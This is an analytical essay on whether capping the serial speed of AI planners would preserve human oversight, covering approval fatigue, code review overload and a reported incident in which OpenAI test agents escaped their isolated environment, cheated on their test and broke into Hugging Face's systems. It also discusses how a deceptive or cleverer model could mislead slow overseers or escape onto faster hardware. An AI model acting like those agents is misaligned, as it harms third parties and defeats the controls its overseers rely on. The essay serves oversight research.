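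They also got worse as they went along. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%. Ordinary users reject 3% of all permission prompts, so by that stage the testers were doing little better than someone who rejected prompts at random. (The comparison is loose, because the testers and the ordinary users were different people.)

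The agent waits until the user answers, so the testers could take as long as they wanted to decide, and most of them still missed the danger. Slowing the model down would not have given them more time for that decision. It could have spread the prompts over more hours, but Anthropic measured the decline by the number of prompts, so its figures can't show whether that would help.

The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful than programmers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison finds the fatigue entirely believable. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent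 confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the sessions and because users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

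Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Some of these rejections probably reflect taste rather than a mistake the user caught, so the figure is better evidence that users engage with plans than that they detect errors.

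Many users turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some of these commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

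People also approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, The Decoder reported. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that the default settings required approval of every action, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

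Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.) Someone who approves each action beforehand has little need to interrupt, but once the agent runs without approval, interrupting is the only way to correct it, so the higher rate is not necessarily a sign of greater vigilance. These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, where the agent's speed does limit their oversight. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A model writing throughout at 80 tokens per second would produce 3,600 tokens in that time, which would take 11 minutes to read. The interruption rates also don't show how often people stepped in before any harm was done.

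On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also reports that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to a shared codebase). Removing the prompts therefore moves some of the oversight to whoever reviews the code.

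### Code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (added to the shared code). They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI's work.

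The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

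For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, even though their share fell, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without comment. So reviewers don't seem to have cut back on commented review, and the extra code mostly got a silent approval or no human review. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing wrong.

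The company's delivery times show the same pressure. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first edit to completion. Delays eased in 2026, but pull requests that people commented on remained slower than before the surge. The slowest tenth of those took more than about 63 hours before the surge, about 114 at the worst point, and about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, since those reviewers had not become any faster.

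Standard measures of quality barely changed. Developers merged 85% of their pull requests at the end of the period, down slightly from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change ("reverts") fell a little. He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written code needed repairs soon after it was merged. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled pull request than within a week of another one, but they were also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier.

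The merge rate provides almost no evidence about the quality of review, because a company that approved every change unread would merge 100% of them. The revert rate is more informative, and its stability is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a revert only happens when somebody finds a fault and chooses to undo the change, and people may find fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. The revert rate also misses unexploited security holes and working code that no employee understands. He and colleagues had no records of bug reports or outages that might have filled these gaps. The AI label may also have gone mostly to safer changes.

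Alternatively, the reviews that disappeared may have caught few bugs. Jacek Czerwonka, Michaela Greiler and Jack Tilford (2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. If that was also true here, the main loss would be the knowledge of the code that reviewers gain and share, which revert rates don't measure either.

The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may see smaller effects. The company's target also gave everyone a reason to approve pull requests, and the data can't separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of volume. The study didn't measure how fast the models ran. A cap on their speed would have reduced the reviewers' workload only if it had led developers to submit fewer pull requests.

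### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Anthropic's testers became less watchful within a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents also weakens people over the longer term, and that current designs make this worse. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

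They argue that testing can't cover everything an agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. This job usually falls to the user, who is also trying to get her own work done. She faces a long, dense record of the agent's reasoning and a stream of requests, which she starts to approve out of habit. Because the agent now does the task, she also loses the practice she needs to spot mistakes, a problem Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation."

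Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using signals of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later users less critical. Research supports parts of this loop. For example, people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them more readily than other people would. Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a risk, not something they have observed.

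Their position paper presents no new data. It cites strong evidence that attention fades, and Anthropic's experiment adds to that evidence. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is not as strong. One study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent.

Two other studies come closer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI assistance to 22.4% afterwards. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand.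 Neither study followed people who supervised agents for months, which would be the direct test.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are improving too quickly for habits to settle. In the Claude Code data, people do adapt, but often by turning the prompts off. Whether this is a problem depends on whether experienced users have learned which actions are safe to ignore, and approval rates don't measure that.

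Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but say they would not solve the problem because users need the same attention and knowledge to make use of them. They also argue against relying on better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated that level of reliability, and training on the approvals of inattentive users could make models less reliable.

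They propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Two of these, planting known errors and having users commit to their own view before they see the agent's, appeared in earlier experiments. Developers could also reserve prompts for decisions that need human judgement and group related actions into one review. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and send anyone who misses planted errors for rest or retraining. Whoever approves an action should not benefit from its approval, and reviewers should not have to meet output targets. The company that He and colleagues studied did roughly the opposite when it measured success by merged pull requests.

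People rejected 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts, which fits the advice to ask fewer, larger questions. Some of the other proposals are new, such as checking whether an agent's writing gets easier to skim as its overseer tires. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how people review is a form of workplace surveillance. Breaks and unaided practice also take up working hours, so an organisation that adopted them would need to add reviewers or let its agents do less.

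### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had designed the test environment to isolate them from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except those for 16 July, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, took from a conference talk by the company.

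| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden access |
| 26 June | Took control of an internal OpenAI service | |
| 27 June | | Staff investigated an automatic alert, traced it to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI found the compromise, took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed testing |
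| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected too |
| 19 July | | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked this activity to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

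Hugging Face therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

The agents worked quickly. About 1,200 of them were involved between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), and they found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. In Willison's account, they went from first gaining access at Hugging Face to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

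OpenAI took about a day to get from detection on 19 July to containment on 20 July. There had been signs of trouble well before the agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. An OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access about six weeks before the break-in, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before it. Even if nobody had noticed anything until 8 July, an equally quick response would have stopped the agents two days before the break-in. If the break-in had been the first sign, the agents' speed would have made a one-day response too late.

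Most of the delay therefore came from failures of monitoring and judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's brief, which found that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until July. After the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents' communication with each other mattered. The agents were then back on the internet for 11 days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

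OpenAI left out some of the monitoring deliberately. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full abilities. OpenAI's technical report claims that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reported on the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting only from 7 to 13 July. The detailed account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

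Slower agents might still have helped. At a tenth of the speed, they would have taken a month instead of three days to break into Hugging Face after regaining internet access, much longer than the 11 days OpenAI needed to detect them. But detection would probably have taken longer too, because slower agents leave fewer signs. Heavy activity caused the outage on 4 July and prompted OpenAI to investigate properly. Extra time would also have helped the staff who handled the alert on 27 June very little, since they had already traced it to the test and decided to let the test continue.

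## Why slow the most capable component

The agents that broke into Hugging Face planned with language models and acted through ordinary software. A selective cap would have slowed the planning and left the software alone. The argument for this kind of cap has four steps:

1. People control a system only if they can respond before its harm becomes irreversible.
2. The faster a system plans, the less time people have to respond.
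3. The general component can produce plans nobody foresaw, so people can't always prepare a response in advance.
4. Slowing the general component therefore recovers the most control for the least lost usefulness.

### Machines that outrun their controllers

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine because they are too slow, even if the machine is no cleverer than they are. He compared this to a car that may hit a wall before its driver can react. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) uses the same comparison and adds that perfect brakes wouldn't solve the problem. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before the brakes engage.

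Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because people also have to know when to use it. He compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are.

In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that nobody wanted the bottles. A bottle factory is slow compared with a computer, but this one still made bottles faster than its owner got news of sales. The right limit on a machine's speed therefore depends on how quickly its overseers get information. A single cap in tokens per second would be too strict for some uses and too loose for others.

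Wiener advised that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they want. He did not propose a speed limit, which addresses the same problem by letting people who aren't sure still interrupt the machine. He also warned that understanding a machine might take years or even generations longer than the machine takes to act. No practical speed limit could make up for a delay that long.

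In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg describes a "cybernetic gap" in speed between a computation and its controllers, and an "ethical gap" between the computation and the human world that sets its goals. At the kettle shop, a supervisor who can't stop a wrong refund in time faces a cybernetic gap. If the managers need a month to revise the refund policy while the agent meets a new kind of claim every hour, they face an ethical gap. Sandberg expects both gaps to grow. He estimated that computer switches were about five orders of magnitude slower than the hard physical limits.

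Sandberg applies the response-time condition to whole organisations and points out that control can fail suddenly. Someone steering a boat with a slight delay can still hold a course, but with a longer delay each correction arrives too late and makes the boat sway more. A modest speed cap might therefore achieve nothing if it leaves the system just too fast for its overseers, while a slightly lower cap restores control. To set the cap, a regulator would need to measure how long overseers take to respond.

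Speeding up the overseers would also close the gap. AI Impacts lists this among its counterarguments, since AI may speed up the detection of risks as well as the risks themselves. But if people hand detection to another machine, they have to judge whether it detects the right risks. AI Impacts also questions whether deliberate steering has done much to help civilisations survive. That doubt matters for predictions about humanity's future, but much less for an agent with access to a bank account, because a person can clearly change the result by intervening.

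### When slower planning gives people more time

Slowing a model adds to the decision window only if the model still has planning to do after the first visible sign of trouble:

decision window = tokens still to write ÷ serial speed + time other software takes + time the result stays reversible

Suppose an agent is breaking into a company's network, and an alarm sounds when it has 200 steps left. Each step takes 800 tokens of reasoning and two seconds of waiting for other software. In the mistaken bulk refund, by contrast, the first sign of trouble appears after the language model has sent its request, when the payment program still needs ten seconds to finish.

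| Serial speed (tokens/s) | Time left to stop the break-in | Time left to stop the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 80 | 40 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 5 hours 40 minutes | 10 seconds |

A security team that needs an hour to respond would fail against a model running at 80 tokens per second and succeed against one running at 8. The supervisor at the shop would gain nothing from a slower model. A cap therefore helps most against plans with many steps, where the model has to see each result before deciding what to do next.

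Faster planning also matters less when physical processes limit how fast a system can act. Sandberg notes that a fast controller has to wait for motors to move and signals to return. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, considers an imaginary chamber in which a person can live through far more time than passes outside. It finds surprisingly few good uses for the chamber, partly because speeding up one stage of a project does little when other stages take most of the time. But it argues that an artificial mind would escape most of the chamber's disadvantages and could use the extra thinking time well.

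*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that major scientific discoveries depend on experiments that take months or years, so even a superintelligent system would become more competent only gradually. If that is right, faster planning greatly shortens the decision window for hacking, programming or moving money, but shortens it much less for developing a new material or building a factory.

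### Plans nobody foresaw

If people can foresee a failure, they can often write a rule that blocks it, and a rule works at any speed. Extra time is most valuable when no rule fits. Sandberg makes a similar point about Nick Bostrom's scenarios for the arrival of superintelligence. If events move too fast for careful deliberation but slowly enough for some response, people can still carry out actions they planned beforehand.

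Narrow programs can surprise people too. Wiener described a checkers program that learned from its games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics nobody had foreseen. But it could only make legal checkers moves. A general component with access to email, a customer database and a bank account has no such limit, because it can combine them in ways their designers never considered. For example, some of OpenAI's agents got into another company's servers when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test.

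Generality alone may not justify slowing a component, though. Aguirre locates the danger in a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and notes that existing systems may have only one or two of these, such as general systems that need constant human oversight. A general model that only answers questions can give bad advice, but a person has to act on it. The case for a speed cap is much stronger once the model has tools and permission to use them.

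*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. A speed limit that covered only the few most capable models would miss an older general model that a company had carelessly given access to its payments. "Most capable component" should therefore mean the most general part of each system that can act, even if it is not among the world's best models.

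### What a cap costs

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that slowing the general component sacrifices the least usefulness. It holds when planning takes a small share of the time. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a language model for 5 seconds in every 10 minutes to choose its next job, and motor controllers do the rest. A model one-tenth as fast would take 50 seconds, making the cycle only 7.5% longer. If the model planned the next job while the robot was still working, the delay would disappear.

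It fails when the general component does most of the work itself. Cerebras' test implied that writing tokens took about 88% of the time on professional tasks at standard speed. Writing them ten times more slowly would make such tasks take almost nine times as long. In the kettle case, the reply would take 102 seconds instead of 12. A customer who had emailed would hardly notice the delay, but a programmer waiting for each change to her code would.

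A cap also lowers the quality of answers needed by a deadline, because current models do better on hard problems when they can write more reasoning first. In 11 minutes, Claude Opus 5.5 can write reasoning that would take more than three hours to write at the pace a human reads. If it were capped at that pace, someone who needed an answer in 11 minutes would get one based on much less reasoning.

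Mandatory delays before certain actions are often a less burdensome option. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* favours such restrictions on the grounds that the immediate danger comes from a system's control over critical infrastructure rather than its intelligence. It adds that approval delays hold back a superintelligent agent disproportionately because the agent wastes so little time elsewhere.

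In an invented example, a project takes a human team 100 days of work and 30 days of waiting for approvals, while an AI system does the same work in one day. The system works 100 times as fast but finishes the project only about four times as soon, after 31 days instead of 130. Waiting for approvals takes up 23% of the team's time and 97% of the system's. A company with fast agents therefore has a much stronger reason to weaken the approvals.

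When people know which action is dangerous, delaying that action gives them more control than a cap and slows the system less. For example, a five-minute hold on payments would let the kettle shop cancel its mistaken refunds without slowing the language model. A cap works better when people don't know which action to delay, because it slows every multi-step plan, including those that use tools nobody thought to restrict. It can also reduce the number of approval requests, which matters because a reviewer who approves 97% of what she sees won't become more careful when a faster agent sends her ten times as much.

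So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one it reaches. Delays and limits on known dangerous actions should usually come first, with a cap on the general component as a backup against dangers people failed to list.

### The chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Aguirre developed the argument about speed further in *Control Inversion* (2025), which holds that superintelligent AI would absorb its makers' power instead of adding to it. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her rapidly growing company. If she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. The ratio affects everything else she does:

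| What she does | Her time | Work the company does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question and hears the answer | 5 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Reads a report | 1 hour | 50 hours, more than a working week |
| Sleeps | 8 hours | 400 hours, or ten working weeks |
| Takes a holiday | 2 weeks | 16,800 hours, or about eight working years |

By the time she finishes the report, it is more than a week out of date. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5's fast mode writes up to about 45 times as fast as people read, although reading speed is only a rough measure of speed of thought.

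A selective cap would slow the company's planners to her speed and leave its warehouse and payroll running at fifty times that speed. Overnight, the company would do ten weeks of work on yesterday's plans but only eight hours of new planning. She would still be broadly in charge in the morning if yesterday's plans were sound, but a mistake in one of them would already have had ten weeks' worth of consequences.

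Control depends on more than the speed ratio. A company board that meets six days a year is present for about one-fortieth of the working year, yet boards can control companies. They approve the largest decisions beforehand, can dismiss managers, and can rely on auditors and courts. Most managers also broadly share the board's aims. Aguirre's analogy combines the difference in speed with limited information and diverging goals. A cap would remove the difference in speed and ease the information problem, but the company's goals could still differ from its chief executive's.

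*Control Inversion* lists five requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The last two depend heavily on having enough time, so a speed cap would help with both. It would help less with understanding the system and setting boundaries, and it would not provide a way to change the system's goals. Aguirre considers control of superintelligence essentially unattainable on the present path, but he thinks it might be possible in theory with systems that gain capability gradually and are formally verified, meaning their makers can prove mathematically how they will behave.

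### Speed, quality and Leong's proposal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom estimated that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

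A low enough speed cap would turn a superintelligence whose only advantage is speed into something like an ordinary colleague. It would not do this to a quality superintelligence, because its overseers might be unable to understand its ideas at any speed. Many slow copies working together could also recover some of the lost speed.

Lester Leong tried to turn this distinction into a safety method with his "slowed ASI" proposal of 2024. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He treats intelligence as a product:

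total intelligence ∝ quality × speed × number of agents

A developer could raise the quality of a system while lowering its speed by at least as much, so that weaker but faster systems, or people, could supervise it. Leong gives the example of a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. People would have plenty of time to study the theory as it emerged.

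The formula works better as an illustration than as a measurement because quality has no agreed unit. Nobody can say how much slower a system would have to be to compensate for being twice as clever. Multiplying speed by quality also implies that enough speed can make up for any shortage of quality, which Leong is unsure about. He mentions the common objection that chimpanzees wouldn't discover relativity even in a million years.

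To make the limit hard to remove, Leong suggested running the system on slow materials, such as computers built from DNA or enzymes. He expected developers to train it on ordinary fast chips and then move it. A version that could run fast would therefore exist first, and anyone who copied it could avoid the limit.

Leong's follow-up, *AI alignment via slow substrates*, tested how much delay a capable system can tolerate. He had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI language model, play the strategy game StarCraft II against the game's weakest built-in opponent, a simple rule-based program. The model received text descriptions of the game and replied with orders. Each response took about six seconds while the game kept running, and Leong added further delays.

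| Added delay per response | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 6 seconds | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 9 |
| 18 seconds | 7 |
| 25 seconds | 2 |
| 31 seconds | 0 |

Ten games per setting is a small sample, but a fall from ten wins to none is unlikely to be due to chance. Half the drop came between 18 and 25 seconds, which fits Sandberg's point that control can fail suddenly. In one lost game, the model correctly identified that it needed more buildings and soldiers, but it had 12,120 units of the game's currency unspent and an "army" made up entirely of workers.

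The experiment shows that a simple, fast system can defeat a cleverer, slow one when the result depends on reacting quickly. This is encouraging for Leong's proposal, but the built-in opponent only had to destroy the model's buildings. A supervisor has the harder task of working out whether a plan is harmful, which StarCraft doesn't test. The model also hadn't been trained to play with long delays, and a player who expected them might have built its defences earlier.

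### A slow plan can end in one fast act

A model could spend a month on a plan that ends with a single command to delete a company's records and backups. Rosenbacke and colleagues state that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand. A speed cap would give people that month to step in, but this helps only if the plan is visible and somebody recognises the danger in it.

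Defenders of selective caps can reply that large organisations already work this way, with senior people deciding strategy slowly while others carry out routine work fast. Sandberg describes how an empire can let distant governors respond to rebellions, because rebels might dig in and raise their own army before troops arrived from the capital. He also notes that constitutions, which change slowly, sit above laws and policies that change faster. In an AI system, people could check the instructions the slow planner sends to the fast components. These instructions would be far fewer than individual actions, and they could be in plain language.

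Plain language doesn't guarantee that people will foresee the result. "Refund everyone who bought this item" is clear, but a reader can't tell from it whether 400 customers will get refunds or 10,000. Programmers know what each line of their code does and still get surprises when it runs. The objection therefore shows that a speed cap on the general component isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself, but it doesn't defeat a cap combined with limits on what the fast components may do, such as a maximum of 500 refunds per job in a payment program.

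### Slow output can still mislead

The testers Anthropic hired had unlimited time for each permission prompt, and most of them still approved a dangerous command. A deceptive model could mislead its overseers just as well at 8 tokens per second as at 80, and the slow pace might even make its plan look more carefully considered.

Extra time helps when people use it to look for independent evidence. A clerk who has two minutes rather than 12 seconds can open the customer's photograph of the broken kettle instead of having to trust the model's description. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* adds that an AI system that talked people into granting it control would still have to get past other institutional and technical barriers. Deceiving one person is not enough if someone else has to approve the transfer of control based on separate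 evidence.

A deeper disagreement is about the mistakes people would still miss. Suppose that running a system slowly, with reversible actions, lets people catch 95% of its mistakes. An optimist would accept that rate, use the slow system to learn what goes wrong, and gradually speed it up on the tasks where it had proved reliable. A pessimist would expect most of the danger to come from the other 5%, because those mistakes look fine until the damage is done. They are also rare, so a slow trial would provide few examples to learn from.

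Sandberg's analysis suggests that each side is right about different problems. He argues that slowing down helps most with problems that people solve through experience, and less with those that require forethought or insight. A cap should therefore work well against frequent, visible errors and poorly against rare or deliberately hidden ones. This considerably limits the argument for a cap, but most errors in refunds, bookings or code are visible.

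### A capped system may be too slow in an emergency

Criminals won't obey a speed cap. If an attacker's agent ran at 750 tokens per second and the defender's at 8, the attacker would finish the 200 steps in the earlier example in 10 minutes. In that time, the defender could write fewer than 5,000 tokens of analysis. Leong's experiment also illustrates this risk, since his slowed model knew how to defend itself and still lost.

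Many emergencies don't need a general component. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them, and an airbag's control unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. A slow planner can also prepare responses in advance for narrow programs to carry out. For example, a company could decide days before an attack which servers to disconnect, and its software could then disconnect them in a second once the attack began.

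A speed cap is still a problem for defense against new kinds of attack that require fast and flexible reasoning. A rule could let a responsible person lift the cap on a defensive system for a few hours, but a mistake by the general component would then be hardest to catch just when it might do the most damage. Companies would also be tempted to call ordinary competition an emergency. The need for fast defense rules out one uniform cap for every use, but it doesn't justify running a refund agent or an office assistant at full speed.

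### A slow mind can still be cleverer than its overseers

Wiener observed that Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated less intelligent masters. The slaves had no advantage in speed. In chess, a grandmaster who plays 30 amateurs at once has roughly one-thirtieth of each opponent's thinking time per game, but usually wins nearly every game.

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than her jailers. He argued that within a few years of her own time, she would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set her free. Five years for her would be less than three minutes for them. A cap on her speed would give the jailers the full five years, but she might still be clever enough to give advice they would follow without seeing where it led.

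*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that people who shared control with a superintelligent system would eventually lose their part in it, because they couldn't keep up and would have nothing of value to offer. A speed limit on the system removes only the first of these reasons.

Cleverness matters less where people can check an answer more easily than find it. A mathematician may be able to verify in a week a proof she couldn't have discovered in a lifetime, and extra time helps her verify it. Leong hopes this is true more widely, because people and superintelligent machines would both have general intelligence, so people might catch up if given enough time. He presents this as a conjecture and accepts that a large enough difference in quality might make any slowdown useless.

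The objection limits the argument for current systems, whose plans a competent person can usually follow given enough time, but defeats it for a system far more capable than all of its overseers, because they could meet every deadline and still approve the wrong plan. Leong agrees that slow hardware alone wouldn't contain such a system, which might eventually find a way onto faster machines. He hoped to test next whether a weaker but much faster model can supervise a stronger one, which would help show how large a difference in ability extra time can offset.

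## What a speed cap would limit, and how it could be enforced

A legal cap must specify a unit and a number, and companies can then increase whatever the rule doesn't limit. If a law capped the kettle shop's language model at 8 tokens per second per copy, each reply would take 102 seconds. The shop could still pay 3,000 refunds an hour by running at least 85 copies, compared with 10 at normal speed.

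### Four units for a cap

| Unit | What it holds down | What it leaves free | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per copy | How fast one chain of reasoning advances | The number of copies, and how much each token achieves | Time the output or check the provider's logs |
| FLOP/s per connected system | The total work of copies that share results | Whether a few fast copies or many slow ones do the work | Count operations on the chips, or count the chips |
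| Number of copies | How many tasks run at once | The speed of each copy | Count running conversations in the operator's software |
| Consequential actions per hour | Effects on the outside world | All planning and reasoning | Check the logs of the programs that act |

Of these, only tokens per second per copy directly gives an overseer more time to follow a plan as it develops. AI companies already record something close to it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the usage record for each response shows whether it ran at fast or standard speed, and customers have a limit on fast tokens per minute. That limit applies to a customer's total, so it doesn't restrict any one copy. Outsiders can also time a model's output, as Artificial Analysis does. The measure's weak point is its reliance on tokens, because developers choose how much text a token covers, and researchers have built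 experimental models that do some of their reasoning in internal numbers without writing it out.

Copies are hard to count because one chip can serve hundreds of conversations from a single set of weights, and an agent can start helpers partway through a task. A limit on actions has to count each payment rather than each request, or one command could still refund 10,000 customers. Someone also has to list the consequential actions beforehand, so this limit, like a mandatory delay, misses dangers nobody thought of.

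### Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second

The most specific published proposal, in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, is a hard limit on the rate of computation used to produce a model's outputs. The limit would start at 10²⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and could be adjusted later. Companies would have to report any model that runs above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A separate cap of 10²⁷ operations would cover the total computation that goes into a model, mostly in training. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent superintelligence, rather than to give the supervisors of today's agents time to react.

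The appendices to the essay define the rate this way:

inference compute rate = computation used to produce the next output ÷ time between outputs

Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the output, including work by other models and ordinary software. Two computations count as connected unless there is a clear reason to think they are independent. If another AI system wrote the input, its computation counts too, and the count stops only where a person has made a significant change. If a clerk forwarded one model's text to another without editing it, the first model's computation would still count.

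This definition leaves open whether separate copies of a model should be counted together. If a company's copies answer five million strangers, no copy's work can affect another's answer, so each conversation should have its own small rate. But for a model running steadily, Aguirre suggests using the total speed of the whole computing cluster as an approximation. By his rough conversion, about 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the largest AI data centres now hold many more than that. The approximation would therefore ban some existing services that the exact definition might not restrict at all. For a team of copies that constantly exchange results, the two methods give much the same rate.

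To convert the limit into tokens, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses the standard estimate of two operations per active weight per token (one multiplication and one addition). For a model with 100 billion active weights:

10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ operations per token) = 500 million tokens per second

At 100 tokens per second each, that is five million copies. Reading their output as it appeared would take about 94 million people. The same conversion works for the lower thresholds in the appendices. The chip numbers are based on the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

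| Computing rate | What would apply | H100 chips | Tokens per second | Copies at 100 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Reporting, and regular permission from a remote overseer | 1,000 | 5 million | 50,000 |
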